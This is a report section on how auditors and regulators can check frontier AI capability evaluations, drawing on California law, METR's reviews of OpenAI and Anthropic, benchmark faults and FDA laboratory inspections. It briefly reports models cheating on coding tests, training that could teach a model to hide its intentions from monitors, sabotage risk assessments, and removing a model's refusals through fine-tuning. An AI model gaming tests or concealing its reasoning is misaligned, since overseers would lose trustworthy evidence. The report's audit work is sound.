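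The voluntary tier fits testers better. An applicant must tell the state which benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use, but it does not have to carry out compliance audits to qualify. California could therefore designate organisations that are good at running models, even though its laws define an audit as something other than running models. An analysis by the California Senate shows that in 2025 AB 1405 applied only to audits required by another state law. The enacted definition also includes voluntary audits.

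### The September order and the November recommendations

On 18 September, nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered officials to implement them faster. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) followed revelations that AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, in some cases undetected for months. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months before the statutory deadline, and to set up the auditor register by 1 December 2027, 13 months early. Mondaq gives both May and December for the register, but the order's May date applies only to the verification organisations. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029.

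The order also required the agency to report by 16 November 2026 on whether stronger laws were feasible. One idea was to place verification organisations inside the large developers' laboratories to conduct "periodic audits and evaluations", which would combine process audits with reruns. Another was to require independent verification of the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already have to file. The agency also had to consider an emergency shutdown mechanism and a wider definition of the incidents that companies must report.

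The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated the day of the deadline, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, and Newsom presented it in Washington two days later. It recommends that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards. It also recommends that developers undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported. Licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into test procedures, have sufficient access to the models, and give regulators unredacted findings.

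The vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have had an auditor check that a company had tested its model. The new plan goes much further by having outsiders test the model too. They would also test models during training, before release, when the European Commission's powers are least certain. In the fictional developer's case, a verification organisation could run its own cyber tasks on the model before the company had finalised its one-page report, and the state would see the result even if the company disliked it.

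The experts also recommend that California license verification organisations and be able to revoke the licence of one that loses its independence or lacks the necessary skill. They suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to evaluations, so that developers no longer pick their own. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported a reason for this from a state Senate hearing, where Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluation group METR, said that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them. SB 813 bans payments that depend on an audit's result, but auditors can still hope to be hired again.

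The recommendations bind no one until the legislature acts. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Legislators would then face a timing problem again, because the criteria for verification organisations are not due until May. A testing mandate that took effect before then would have no designated testers. A later start date would solve this, as it would have in SB 53.

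### Similar measures outside California

SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi and colleagues. New York's version, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require an outside audit or an independent test. The fictional developer could comply with both laws without anyone else reading its logs or running its model.

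At the federal level, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to "self-police". The accord provides for internal controls and a board committee, with an external auditor as the outside check. It is voluntary, so a company that failed to appoint an auditor would not be breaking the law.

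## How to audit the records of one evaluation

Suppose an auditor has access to the fictional developer's files, either by law or at the company's invitation. She wants to know whether they support the one-page report, which lists 82 of 200 tasks as solved. The audit takes eight steps: get the pre-run versions of the test plan and threshold, list every run, match the tested checkpoint to the released one, read a random sample of transcripts, recompute the score, judge the elicitation, judge the test itself, and check how the result was used in the decision. She should do the first three before opening any logs, or she could spend a week checking the wrong run.

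### The plan, the runs and the checkpoint

The test plan should name the tasks, the harness, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the threshold, and say what the team will do if a run breaks down. The auditor needs proof of the plan's date, such as an entry in the company's version-control system, because anyone can write a plan to fit a result they have already seen. (Good Laboratory Practice, the inspection regime for chemical safety tests, also requires a plan in advance.) If the plan is dated after the run, she can't tell whether the company set the 50% threshold before or after it saw the 41% result. She should report the late date as a finding even if 50% seems reasonable.

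To list the runs, she needs the job records from the company's computing cluster and the finance department's records of payments for computing time, as well as the evaluation team's own list. A test of 200 tasks with many attempts at each will appear in both the job and payment records. She should ask for an explanation of every run that is missing from the report. Many will have been left out for innocent reasons, such as an unfinished harness. But the company would struggle to explain why it left out a complete run with 104 tasks solved. For the rest of this example, we assume there was only one full run.

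To check that the tested and released checkpoints match, she can watch the company's engineers compute a hash of each one's weights. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if any part of the file changes. Identical hashes show that the weights are the same, but a mismatch shows only that something changed, so she then needs evidence of what it was. A mismatch may be innocent. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested a near-final checkpoint of OpenAI's gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can now download. They disclosed in a footnote that OpenAI's model card used the release version, so the two sets of numbers are not exactly comparable.

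### Reading transcripts and recounting the score

A transcript is the full record of what the model read, wrote and did during one attempt. The auditor should draw a random sample of transcripts herself and include both solved and failed tasks.

Transcripts of failed tasks can reveal faults in the test setup. In the fictional case, 24 of the 118 failures were software crashes in which the harness lost its connection to the practice computer, so the model could do nothing more. If the auditor reads 15 of the 118 failed transcripts, chosen at random, she has about a 97% chance of seeing at least one crash. She can then search the remaining logs for the same error message to find all 24.

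The records of solved tasks can show that the model didn't do what the test was meant to measure. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped the coding test SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) mentions that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of its runs on one of METR's internal sets of software tasks. A scoring script that checks only the final answer would count many such runs as successes.

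She then recomputes the score from the raw logs, with her own script and the scoring rule in the plan. This can take more care than counting to 82. For its hacking challenges, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 16 attempts per task and a score called pass@12, the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts. Under the usual formula, with *c* successes in *n* attempts,

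pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. A task that the model solved once in 16 attempts therefore counts as 0.75 of a success. An auditor who has only a list of tasks marked "solved" can't check such a score, because she needs the outcome of every attempt.

In the fictional case the count of 82 is correct, but the result depends on how she treats the crashes.

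| Treatment of the 24 crashed tasks | Score |
|---|---|
| Counted as failures, as in the company's report | 82 of 200 (41.0%) |
| Left out | 82 of 176 (46.6%) |
| Counted as solved (the worst case) | 106 of 200 (53.0%) |

If the plan required the team to repeat any crashed task, the company didn't follow it. If the plan didn't mention crashes, the natural choice is to leave the crashed tasks out of the score, which puts the model much closer to the 50% threshold but still under it. This assumes the model would have done about as well on the crashed tasks as on the others. To reach 100 solved tasks, it would have needed to solve 18 of the 24. If it had a 46.6% chance of solving each one, the probability of that is less than 1%. But the crashes may not have been random. If the connection tended to drop during long attempts, the model may have been making good progress when it was cut off, or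 stuck on a hard task. The auditor can look for signs of either in the transcripts, but the only way to find out is to run the 24 tasks again.

### Judging the elicitation

The auditor can also use the logs to check how hard the developer tried to get the model's best work. She should compare the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget with what the developer's own staff use when they want that. She should also check whether the score was still rising when the attempts ran out. If the model solved 60 of 200 tasks by its fifth attempt and 82 by its tenth and last, the score of 41% mostly reflects the developer's decision to stop at ten attempts.

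Refusals need to be counted separately from other failures. A model that declines to help with an attack fails the task, but it may be able to do the work once a user removes its safeguards. Wallace and colleagues found that the released version of gpt-oss scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After further training that removed the refusals and taught it more biology, it scored above the human experts. An auditor who saw only the zero would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the model's knowledge.

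### Faults in the test itself

An evaluation could pass all the checks so far and still have faulty tasks. People who examined the tasks in three well-known tests found many errors in each.

In SWE-bench, a model gets a bug report from a real software project and has to fix the code. Hidden tests check whether the fix works. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which developers then widely used to compare models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later review of 138 of the 500 that an OpenAI model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the 138.

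The most common fault was hidden tests that rejected correct work. One problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a model could fix the bug properly and still fail. Other tests checked for things nobody had asked for. For example, one problem's tests covered three mathematical bugs when its description included only one.

OpenAI also found that all the leading models it examined had seen some of the problems or solutions in training. In one transcript, the tests required a setting that the problem description left out, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes. Faulty tests had therefore lowered the scores of models that solved the problems honestly and given an advantage to models that remembered the answers.

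OpenAI stopped reporting the test and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too, and retracted the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 (27.4% of the public set) were broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately, and by their count 249 (34.1%) were broken. Some faults made models look worse than they were, but others made them look better because weak tests let incomplete fixes pass.

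The best score on those 731 tasks had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of faulty tasks, only 531 were sound, so the top-scoring model must have passed at least 56 faulty ones.

The third case is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The correction a month later addressed errors in 42% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The website systems-analysis.ru lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, out of 350. Scores rose after the correction and the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, at least according to a repost of Epoch's announcements in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in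 42% of problems*.

A faithful replication would have repeated all of these errors and might have matched the original scores exactly. The FrontierMath errors also made models look less capable than they were, which is the direction of error that matters most for safety.

Far fewer faulty tasks would change the conclusion for the fictional developer. Suppose 12 of the failures other than the 24 crashes, or 6% of the original 200 tasks, were on tasks that nobody could solve because the scoring script expected the wrong string. Excluding both the crashes and these tasks makes the score 82 of 164, exactly 50%. The company might reply that it chose the 50% threshold for this set of tasks, faults included, but that would be a fair defence only if it knew about the faults when it chose.

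An auditor can't have six engineers read every task, but she can start with the tasks the model did not solve consistently, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, and have a specialist try to solve a few. This approach is biased toward finding tasks that are unfairly hard, so she also has to examine some of the successes to find tasks that are too easy to pass.

### From the score to the decision

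Finally, she asks for the document that went to whoever approved the release, and compares its date and contents with the logs. If the memo gave the result as 41% and didn't mention the crashes, the approver did not know how close the model was to the threshold. If it did mention them, she looks for the reason the company gave for going ahead without repeating the 24 tasks. She also checks that the company applied the 50% threshold in the dated plan and did not change it before the decision.

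### METR's review of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments

No public example covers all eight steps, but METR has published several reviews of developers' safety evidence that show which steps an outsider can do today.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested how dangerous a malicious user could make the model, because it can't take the weights back once people have downloaded them. Its researchers trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests and to get better at biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of more than a million dollars. They concluded that even this version did not reach "High", the level at which OpenAI's policy requires more safeguards.

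OpenAI asked METR to review the method. METR saw an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts. The preliminary results and the transcripts came from o4-mini, another OpenAI model on which the researchers had tried the method. In this report's terms, the review was a process audit but not a records audit, because METR checked the design of the gpt-oss experiments before OpenAI ran the final versions and could not trace the eventual results back to their logs.

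OpenAI also set the scope, asking for recommendations on better elicitation or additional tests that were relevant to catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

Within those limits, METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. One urgent recommendation was to further check ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3 model was close to the High level and had beaten the experts on all four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a fault in that test could have changed a model's classification. An earlier version did turn out to overestimate performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one.

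OpenAI said it had adopted 9 of the 17 recommendations, while METR counted eight. They probably disagree about the request for clear criteria for the High level, which OpenAI lists as done and METR regards as only partly addressed. OpenAI first answered that it decides through a "holistic process". When METR raised the point again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them, or how it had registered them. METR therefore could not complete the first step of a records audit, which is to see the threshold as it stood before the run. It suggested that developers who need to update their thresholds could show the new ones to outside reviewers before each evaluation.

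METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI asked for one material edit. METR had compared the published paper with the earlier draft when it discussed the missing criteria, and OpenAI had the comparison removed because it treats drafts as confidential. That may well be OpenAI's normal rule, but the removed comparison concerned the subject METR was least satisfied with.

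OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company chose a review over independent tests because few organisations outside the big laboratories have the infrastructure and expertise the experiments needed. Outsiders who tried to repeat them would therefore probably have learned little about the worst case. This is a good reason for not asking METR to redo the training, but a weaker one for not having outsiders test the resulting model, and the biosecurity group SecureBio did run its own biology tests on it. The two checks worked well together because METR examined how OpenAI had made the model more dangerous and SecureBio measured how dangerous it had become.

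### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had much more access to records at Anthropic. In 2025 the company wrote a pilot report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report, a critique by another team inside Anthropic, and sample data from earlier tests of model behaviour.

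METR also gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a set of assumptions for the company to confirm or deny. For example, Anthropic had to state whether anyone had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability, and whether it knew of any reason why the test results might be misleading. A checklist like this makes it harder for a company to leave something out and later claim that nobody asked, but it can't prove that the answers are true.

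Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to keep its intentions out of the text that people monitor. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR agreed that the risk was low, but it could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown, and it had interviewed only one employee by the time it published.

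A staff survey in Anthropic's reports on Claude Opus 4.6 shows why an auditor should ask for raw data. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools, and reported that none of them thought so. METR pointed out in March 2026 that three had first thought it likely and two had thought it already possible. METR understood that all five had changed their minds after Anthropic followed up with them, but it had seen only summaries of those conversations. During its next review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the true result was 15 negative answers and one missing. An auditor with the 16 original forms and the five conversations would probably have found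 the missing answer on the first day.

The wording of the survey was a bigger problem than the count. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even 16 negative answers would have been consistent with a 40% chance. METR judged the evidence in this part of the report inadequate to show that the risk was very low. It still agreed with the conclusion because its own tests and months of public use supported it. A reader told only that METR agreed would think Anthropic's evidence was much stronger than METR did.

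Anthropic also volunteered some problems in private. A scan of its training environments for bad incentives had failed on 4% of them, though staff had checked those by hand. The company also said that one of its sabotage tests had methodological faults and that the model had probably scored too high. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability being tested, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected faults elsewhere in the report. An auditor who finds 24 unreported crashes in one evaluation should likewise be more inclined to expect undetected faults in the developer's other evaluations.

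Anthropic could have vetoed publication of both 2026 reviews. It didn't, although METR reworded one minor point that revealed too much about training. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

### What the auditor should disclose

Readers need to know the terms of an audit. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting them. The form covers who the auditors were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. Throughout, the auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

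The researchers scored 20 published evaluation reports from developers and outside testers on each item, from 0 for no information to 2 for a full account. The overall average was 0.86. Reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluation covered, but only 0.35 on access and 0.15 on how the evaluators were chosen and paid. The scores measure only how much a report disclosed, so a sloppy evaluation could score well if the report described it fully. The form is still a useful minimum. In the fictional audit, readers would learn from it whether the auditor saw all 200 logs or a sample, who drew the sample, and whether the company could edit her findings.

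### What the records cannot show

Some faults appear only when someone runs the test. In 2024, three engineers read and approved each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Later reviewers still found faults, and they knew where to look because a strong model had not solved those problems consistently. An auditor who reads the fictional developer's 200 tasks without attempting any may miss the same kind of fault, especially if the task descriptions look sensible and the error is in the scoring script.

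She also depends on records the developer made. She found the 24 crashes because the harness wrote an error message each time the connection dropped. If the engineers had set the harness to record a dropped connection as "no answer", the logs would show 118 ordinary failures, her recount would give 41%, and she would have no reason to doubt that figure.

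## What laboratory inspections show about auditing test records

Drug and chemical regulators also depend on records that the companies they regulate have made or paid for. In the United States, the rules for such records, called Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), date from 1978. They apply to "nonclinical" safety studies, which use animals, cells or other test systems rather than people. Inspectors have checked laboratories against these rules for more than 45 years, so there is evidence on what records audits catch and miss.

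### The laboratory that made up its data

The rules followed a scandal at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) in Illinois, then the largest private testing laboratory in the country. Companies paid IBT to test whether their products were toxic. It conducted about 22,000 of these studies, 35% to 40% of all tests in private American laboratories, according to Rosner and Markowitz's *“Ashamed” to Put His Name to It* (2023). Both historians have been expert witnesses in lawsuits against Monsanto, IBT's largest customer, but they base their account on internal documents and testimony.

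Some of IBT's work was too careless to be of any use. Wild rats got into the rooms and chewed the feet of the caged ones, and staff replaced dead animals with live ones without recording it. IBT also invented some results. A laboratory assistant testified that nobody had weighed the rats for parts of one long study, and that his superior, Paul Wright, made up the missing weights. IBT was a separate company, but it was not independent of Monsanto. Wright had come to IBT from Monsanto and later went back there. When an IBT draft called a Monsanto chemical "slightly tumorigenic", a Monsanto manager asked for "does not appear to be carcinogenic", and IBT made the change.

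On a routine visit in 1976, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors compared IBT's raw data with its reports and found that they did not match, according to Monsanto's *Testing fraud* (2005). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which approves pesticides, then ordered an audit of every IBT study that supported an approval. Histories of the case usually report that the FDA invalidated 618 of the 867 studies it audited, or 71%. Common Dreams' *"Poison Papers" Snapshot* (2017), an advocacy piece based on the transcript of an EPA meeting, says the EPA accepted a figure of over 80%. At the same meeting, an EPA official said that many of the studies were satisfactory and that the agency would not have all of them replaced.

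The EPA first checked whether the raw data supported a study's final report. If they did, it then checked whether the study met the agency's scientific guidelines. Staff also searched everything on file about a chemical to see which invalid studies the company had to replace. This search took so long that in 1982 the EPA began presuming that a company had to replace an invalid study unless the company could persuade the agency otherwise. It applied the same presumption to studies that a company had chosen not to audit.

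An AI regulator could adopt this presumption. If the fictional developer could not produce the logs for its 200 tasks, the regulator could disregard the 41% result and require a new test, without having to prove that anyone had miscounted. This would be a fairly light burden, since the developer might repeat the test in days or weeks, while replacing a two-year rat study takes at least two years.

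The IBT audits led to many reruns. Hoffman's *Four indicted for falsifying safety data* reports that the EPA asked the maker of the herbicide Sencor and the pesticide Nemacur to repeat IBT's false studies. Monsanto says it repeated all its studies of the original Roundup weedkiller. When the EPA (1983) announced its own GLP standards, it acknowledged that many products had needed lengthy retesting. A court convicted Wright and two other former IBT officials of fraud that year.

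### The rules that make a study auditable

The FDA's rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2023), better known as 21 CFR Part 58. They specify how a laboratory must plan, supervise and record an experiment so that someone else can reconstruct it, but not which experiment to do.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) requires every study to have an approved written protocol that sets out its purpose, methods, measurements, proposed statistics and precautions against bias. A named scientist, the study director, is responsible for the whole study, including the interpretation of its results. The study officially begins on the day the director signs the protocol. The laboratory may change the protocol later, but the director must record the reason and sign and date the change.

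A quality assurance unit monitors each study. Its members work for the same laboratory but must be entirely separate from the people conducting that study. They inspect the study while it is under way, check that the final report reflects the raw data, and sign a statement giving the dates of their inspections. They also keep a master schedule of all the laboratory's nonclinical studies.

That schedule would make it hard for a developer to run its suite three times and report only the lowest score, because all three runs would be on the list. But GLP does not cover "basic exploratory studies", so the developer could keep the run with 104 solved tasks off the schedule by giving it that label. FDA inspectors therefore examine several of the studies that a laboratory has marked as outside GLP.

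Raw data are the original records needed to reconstruct and evaluate the report. The laboratory must archive them along with specimens, such as tissue samples. If a study lasts more than four weeks, it must also keep reserve samples of the substance it tested. Anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original visible, and date, initial and explain the change.

The FDA may inspect and copy all these records except the quality assurance unit's findings and recommendations. An inspector can therefore see when the unit inspected a study but has no right to see what it found. This exception presumably encourages the unit to write frankly about problems.

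### How an FDA inspection works

The FDA aims to inspect laboratories about every two years. It also orders special inspections, for example to verify a study critical to a pending application. It normally gives commercial laboratories no warning. The FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice (Nonclinical Laboratories)* (2025) describes the procedure.

The inspection begins as a management-system audit. The investigator gets the organisation chart, the floor plan and the master schedule, and uses them to choose which studies to examine. She watches work in progress and compares it with the laboratory's written procedures. She also interviews staff, checks how they maintain and calibrate the equipment, and judges whether the quality assurance unit has enough people and time.

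She then audits the records of at least one completed study. If possible, she goes with the staff when they fetch the data, to see how well they store and find it. She compares the protocol with the final report, and the report with the raw data. She picks some of the animals, starting with the control and high-dose groups, and traces each from arrival to the final examination of its tissues. She checks who made each record and when, whether it is the original, and whether anyone changed it. She also checks a sample of the archived specimens against the number and identity given in the report.

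The audit can include a small replication. If the investigator suspects a problem with the test substance, she can take a sample, and an FDA laboratory will analyse it with the same method the company used.

An FDA inspector can seal suspicious records that she has no time to copy. If a laboratory withholds even some of its documents, the FDA treats that as refusing the whole inspection and will not consider the laboratory's study in support of an application.

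After the visit, the FDA puts the inspection in one of three classes. "No action indicated" means the investigator found nothing objectionable, or nothing serious enough to pursue. "Voluntary action indicated" means the investigator found problems but the agency will not act on them. "Official action indicated" can lead to a warning letter, third-party validation of the study, rejection of the study, prosecution, or disqualification of the laboratory.

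The table gives the GLP inspections that the agency classified in each year, from the FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics*.

| Fiscal year | Inspections | No action | Voluntary action | Official action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 33 | 20 | 9 | 4 |
| 2021 | 16 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| 2022 | 33 | 21 | 9 | 3 |
| 2023 | 29 | 16 | 10 | 3 |
| 2024 | 44 | 22 | 22 | 0 |

Only 10 of the 155 inspections (6%) led to official action, although in 2024 investigators found objectionable practices in half the laboratories. Common findings included missing written procedures and protocol changes that nobody had authorised or documented.

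The low rate of official action may mean that most laboratories now keep honest records, or that the FDA is lenient. The agency's wider programme of research inspections offers some evidence of leniency. According to Citeline's *US FDA’s Bioresearch Monitoring Program Should Evaluate Hiring And Retention Strategies*, investigators told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the FDA's drug centre downgrades the classifications they recommend. The numbers of inspections and investigators in that programme have also fallen since 2017.

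### When the records give the fraud away

Cetero Research tested drugs for companies around the world. Some of its studies checked bioequivalence, meaning that a generic drug delivers the same amount of active ingredient into the blood as the original. The GLP rules don't cover these studies because they involve people, but the FDA inspects them in much the same way.

In May 2010, three FDA agents went to Cetero's Houston laboratory because a former employee had alleged that the company manipulated test data. The lead agent had made many routine visits there over the previous decade, according to Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market*. This time, the evidence included a comparison of two sets of records, which showed at least 875 occasions when chemists were recorded as extracting drug samples but were not in the building, MedCity News reported.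 Cetero said the chemists had claimed extra hours to get overtime pay. The FDA replied that this did not explain false entries on ordinary weekdays.

After a records audit, the FDA announced in 2011 that years of Cetero's studies were potentially worthless, and told drug companies that they might need to repeat or confirm them. But it did not withdraw any of the drugs tested in those studies or tell the public which drugs they were.

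The false entries were discovered because the chemists who wrote them did not control the attendance records. An AI auditor uses the same method when checking the list of runs against the finance department's records. The case also shows how much routine inspections can miss, since an insider had to tell the FDA what to look for.

Test records sometimes contain implausible numbers. At the Chinese laboratory Mid-Link, several animals had gained exactly the same weight, and other tests gave identical or nearly identical results. The FDA concluded that the laboratory had copied or otherwise falsified data, and it rejected all of Mid-Link's studies, MedTech Dive reported. A company that had relied on Mid-Link therefore needed new data from elsewhere, even if the data in its own study were genuine.

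A laboratory can also have a quality assurance unit that does little of its job. After inspecting another Chinese laboratory, Jiangsu Kerbio, in January 2025, the FDA found that its unit had failed to inspect studies properly, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Only three of 63 studies had any record that the unit had audited the raw data, according to a commentary by The FDA Group, a consultancy that sells compliance services. The final reports said that the unit had reviewed everything.

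### The dispute over bisphenol A

All these cases concern false or missing records, but the dispute over bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in hard plastics and food can linings, was about how much weight good records deserve. BPA can mimic the hormone oestrogen. In 2008 the FDA concluded in a draft assessment that the amounts people get from food packaging were safe, relying heavily on two industry-funded studies that followed GLP. It gave much less weight to a large number of academic studies, many of which had found effects at low doses but had not followed GLP.

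In 2009, John Peterson Myers, Frederick vom Saal and many colleagues argued in *Environmental Health Perspectives* that the FDA had mistaken GLP for good science. In their view, a finding becomes reliable when researchers use the most sensitive methods and other laboratories replicate the result, and GLP requires neither. They claimed, for instance, that one of the two studies used a strain of rat that responds only weakly to oestrogen. If so, the laboratory could have recorded every measurement perfectly and still had little chance of finding the harm.

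Rochelle Tyl, who had directed both studies, replied in the same journal. She argued that exploratory research and safety testing have different purposes, and that scientists should validate a new kind of measurement before regulators rely on it. Defenders of GLP also point out that an inspector can trace a compliant study back to its raw data, which readers of an ordinary journal article usually can't do.

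Both sides have a point. GLP compliance is a reason to believe that the report accurately records what was observed in the animals, but not that the study used the right animals or measurements. The FDA's critics were therefore right that compliance is a poor way to choose between studies, but this does not make the academic results correct.

The FDA and other US government bodies later tried to settle the matter with a joint programme called CLARITY-BPA, in which academic researchers made their own measurements on animals raised under the same conditions as those in a large GLP study. In 2018 FDA scientists reported minimal effects, while several of the academics saw harm at the lowest dose. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut its estimate of a safe daily intake by a factor of 20,000, but the FDA did not follow. More careful record-keeping could not have resolved the disagreement,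 which was largely about which measurements mattered.

The fictional developer could be in the same position, with a correct count of 82 on tasks that provide little evidence about real attacks. A regulator that accepted the evaluation because its paperwork was in order would repeat the mistake that Myers and his colleagues accused the FDA of making.

### What carries over to AI

Most of the GLP rules have a fairly obvious counterpart in an AI evaluation.

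| GLP rule | Counterpart in AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Signed protocol | Dated test plan with scoring rule and threshold | Test methods change quickly |
| Master schedule | List of every run | A team can call an unwelcome run exploratory |
| Study director | One named person who answers for the evaluation | Several teams may control the model, the test and the release |
| Quality assurance unit | Separate internal reviewers | They may never look at individual tests |
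| Raw data | Logs of every attempt | The harness may record an error wrongly |
| Specimens and reserve samples | Saved checkpoint, tasks and harness | The checkpoint is too valuable to share freely |
| Dated corrections | Version history of scores and scripts | Someone must prevent staff from rewriting it |

A laboratory can't repeat an experiment on a dead rat, but an AI developer that has kept the checkpoint, tasks and harness can repeat a test on the same model as often as it likes. Requiring developers to keep all three would therefore help with both records audits and replications.

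The quality assurance unit is harder to copy. The nearest familiar equivalent is an internal audit unit, which checks a company's controls and reports directly to its board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, examine how such units could work at AI developers. They link this to the EU's Code of Practice, which requires a company to make someone responsible for assessing its risk controls and reporting to the board.

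But an internal audit unit usually picks its subjects from a plan based on the company's main risks, whereas a quality assurance unit must inspect every study. According to Gomez and colleagues, audits of the models themselves, including whether the capability tests reflect real behaviour, give the most direct evidence of danger. They are also the most expensive, go out of date fastest and delay a release the most, while governance audits are cheap and last longer. A company with a tight launch schedule would have good reason to choose governance audits, and its auditors might then never open the 200 logs. A regulator that wants an internal audit unit to act as a quality assurance unit should require it to check each evaluation that supports a release decision.

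AI evaluation lacks the settled test methods that toxicology has. When the EPA reviewed the IBT studies, it could compare the valid ones with its own guidelines. An AI regulator has no agreed test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, and a benchmark can become obsolete soon after experts approve it, as SWE-bench Verified did. For now, regulators could require developers to commit to a test protocol in advance, but could not sensibly prescribe which one.

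AI developers also largely lack a legal duty to keep raw data. California's SB 53 left out the record-keeping rule that was in SB 1047, and the European Commission can request logs, but this is of little use if the developer has already deleted them. This gap would be much easier to close than the lack of settled tests, because storing text is cheap and a legislature could require it without deciding how to test a model.

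AI regulators also lack the FDA's simplest sanction. A drug company needs the agency's approval to sell its product, so the FDA can punish a bad study by refusing to consider it. Developers can release a model in the United States or the EU without such approval. To penalize the developer, a regulator that rejected the fictional report would therefore need some other power, such as the power to fine the developer or order it to stop selling the model.

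## What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows about evaluations

The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is the one most widely held by AI companies, and its audit mostly examines a company's procedures. An FDA inspector, by contrast, starts with a laboratory's standing procedures and then traces at least one study back to its raw data. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud, Microsoft, AWS and IBM among the certificate's holders and calls it "AI's first global trust mark". If the fictional developer put the certificate's logo on its one-page report, a regulator would need to know how much weight to give it.

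### What the standard requires

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard published by two international standards bodies (ISO/IEC, 2023). It sets requirements for how an organisation manages its work developing, providing or using AI, not for the resulting product. It has the same clause structure as their other management standards, such as ISO 9001 for quality and ISO 14001 for environmental impact.

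The table lists the parts of the standard most relevant to evaluations. Plain numbers mark clauses, which every certified company must meet. Numbers beginning with A mark controls from Annex A. Annex B explains how to apply those controls, so NIST, the US standards agency, lists the same topics under B in its guide to the standard's final draft.

| Clause or control | Subject | What it could mean for the fictional developer |
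|---|---|---|
| 6.1.2, 8.2 | Risk assessment | A set method for assessing risks such as cyberattacks, and records of its use |
| 6.1.4, 8.4, A.5.2–A.5.5 | Impact assessment | A documented view of how the model could affect people and society |
| A.6.2.4 | Verification and validation | Documented test methods, with criteria for using them |
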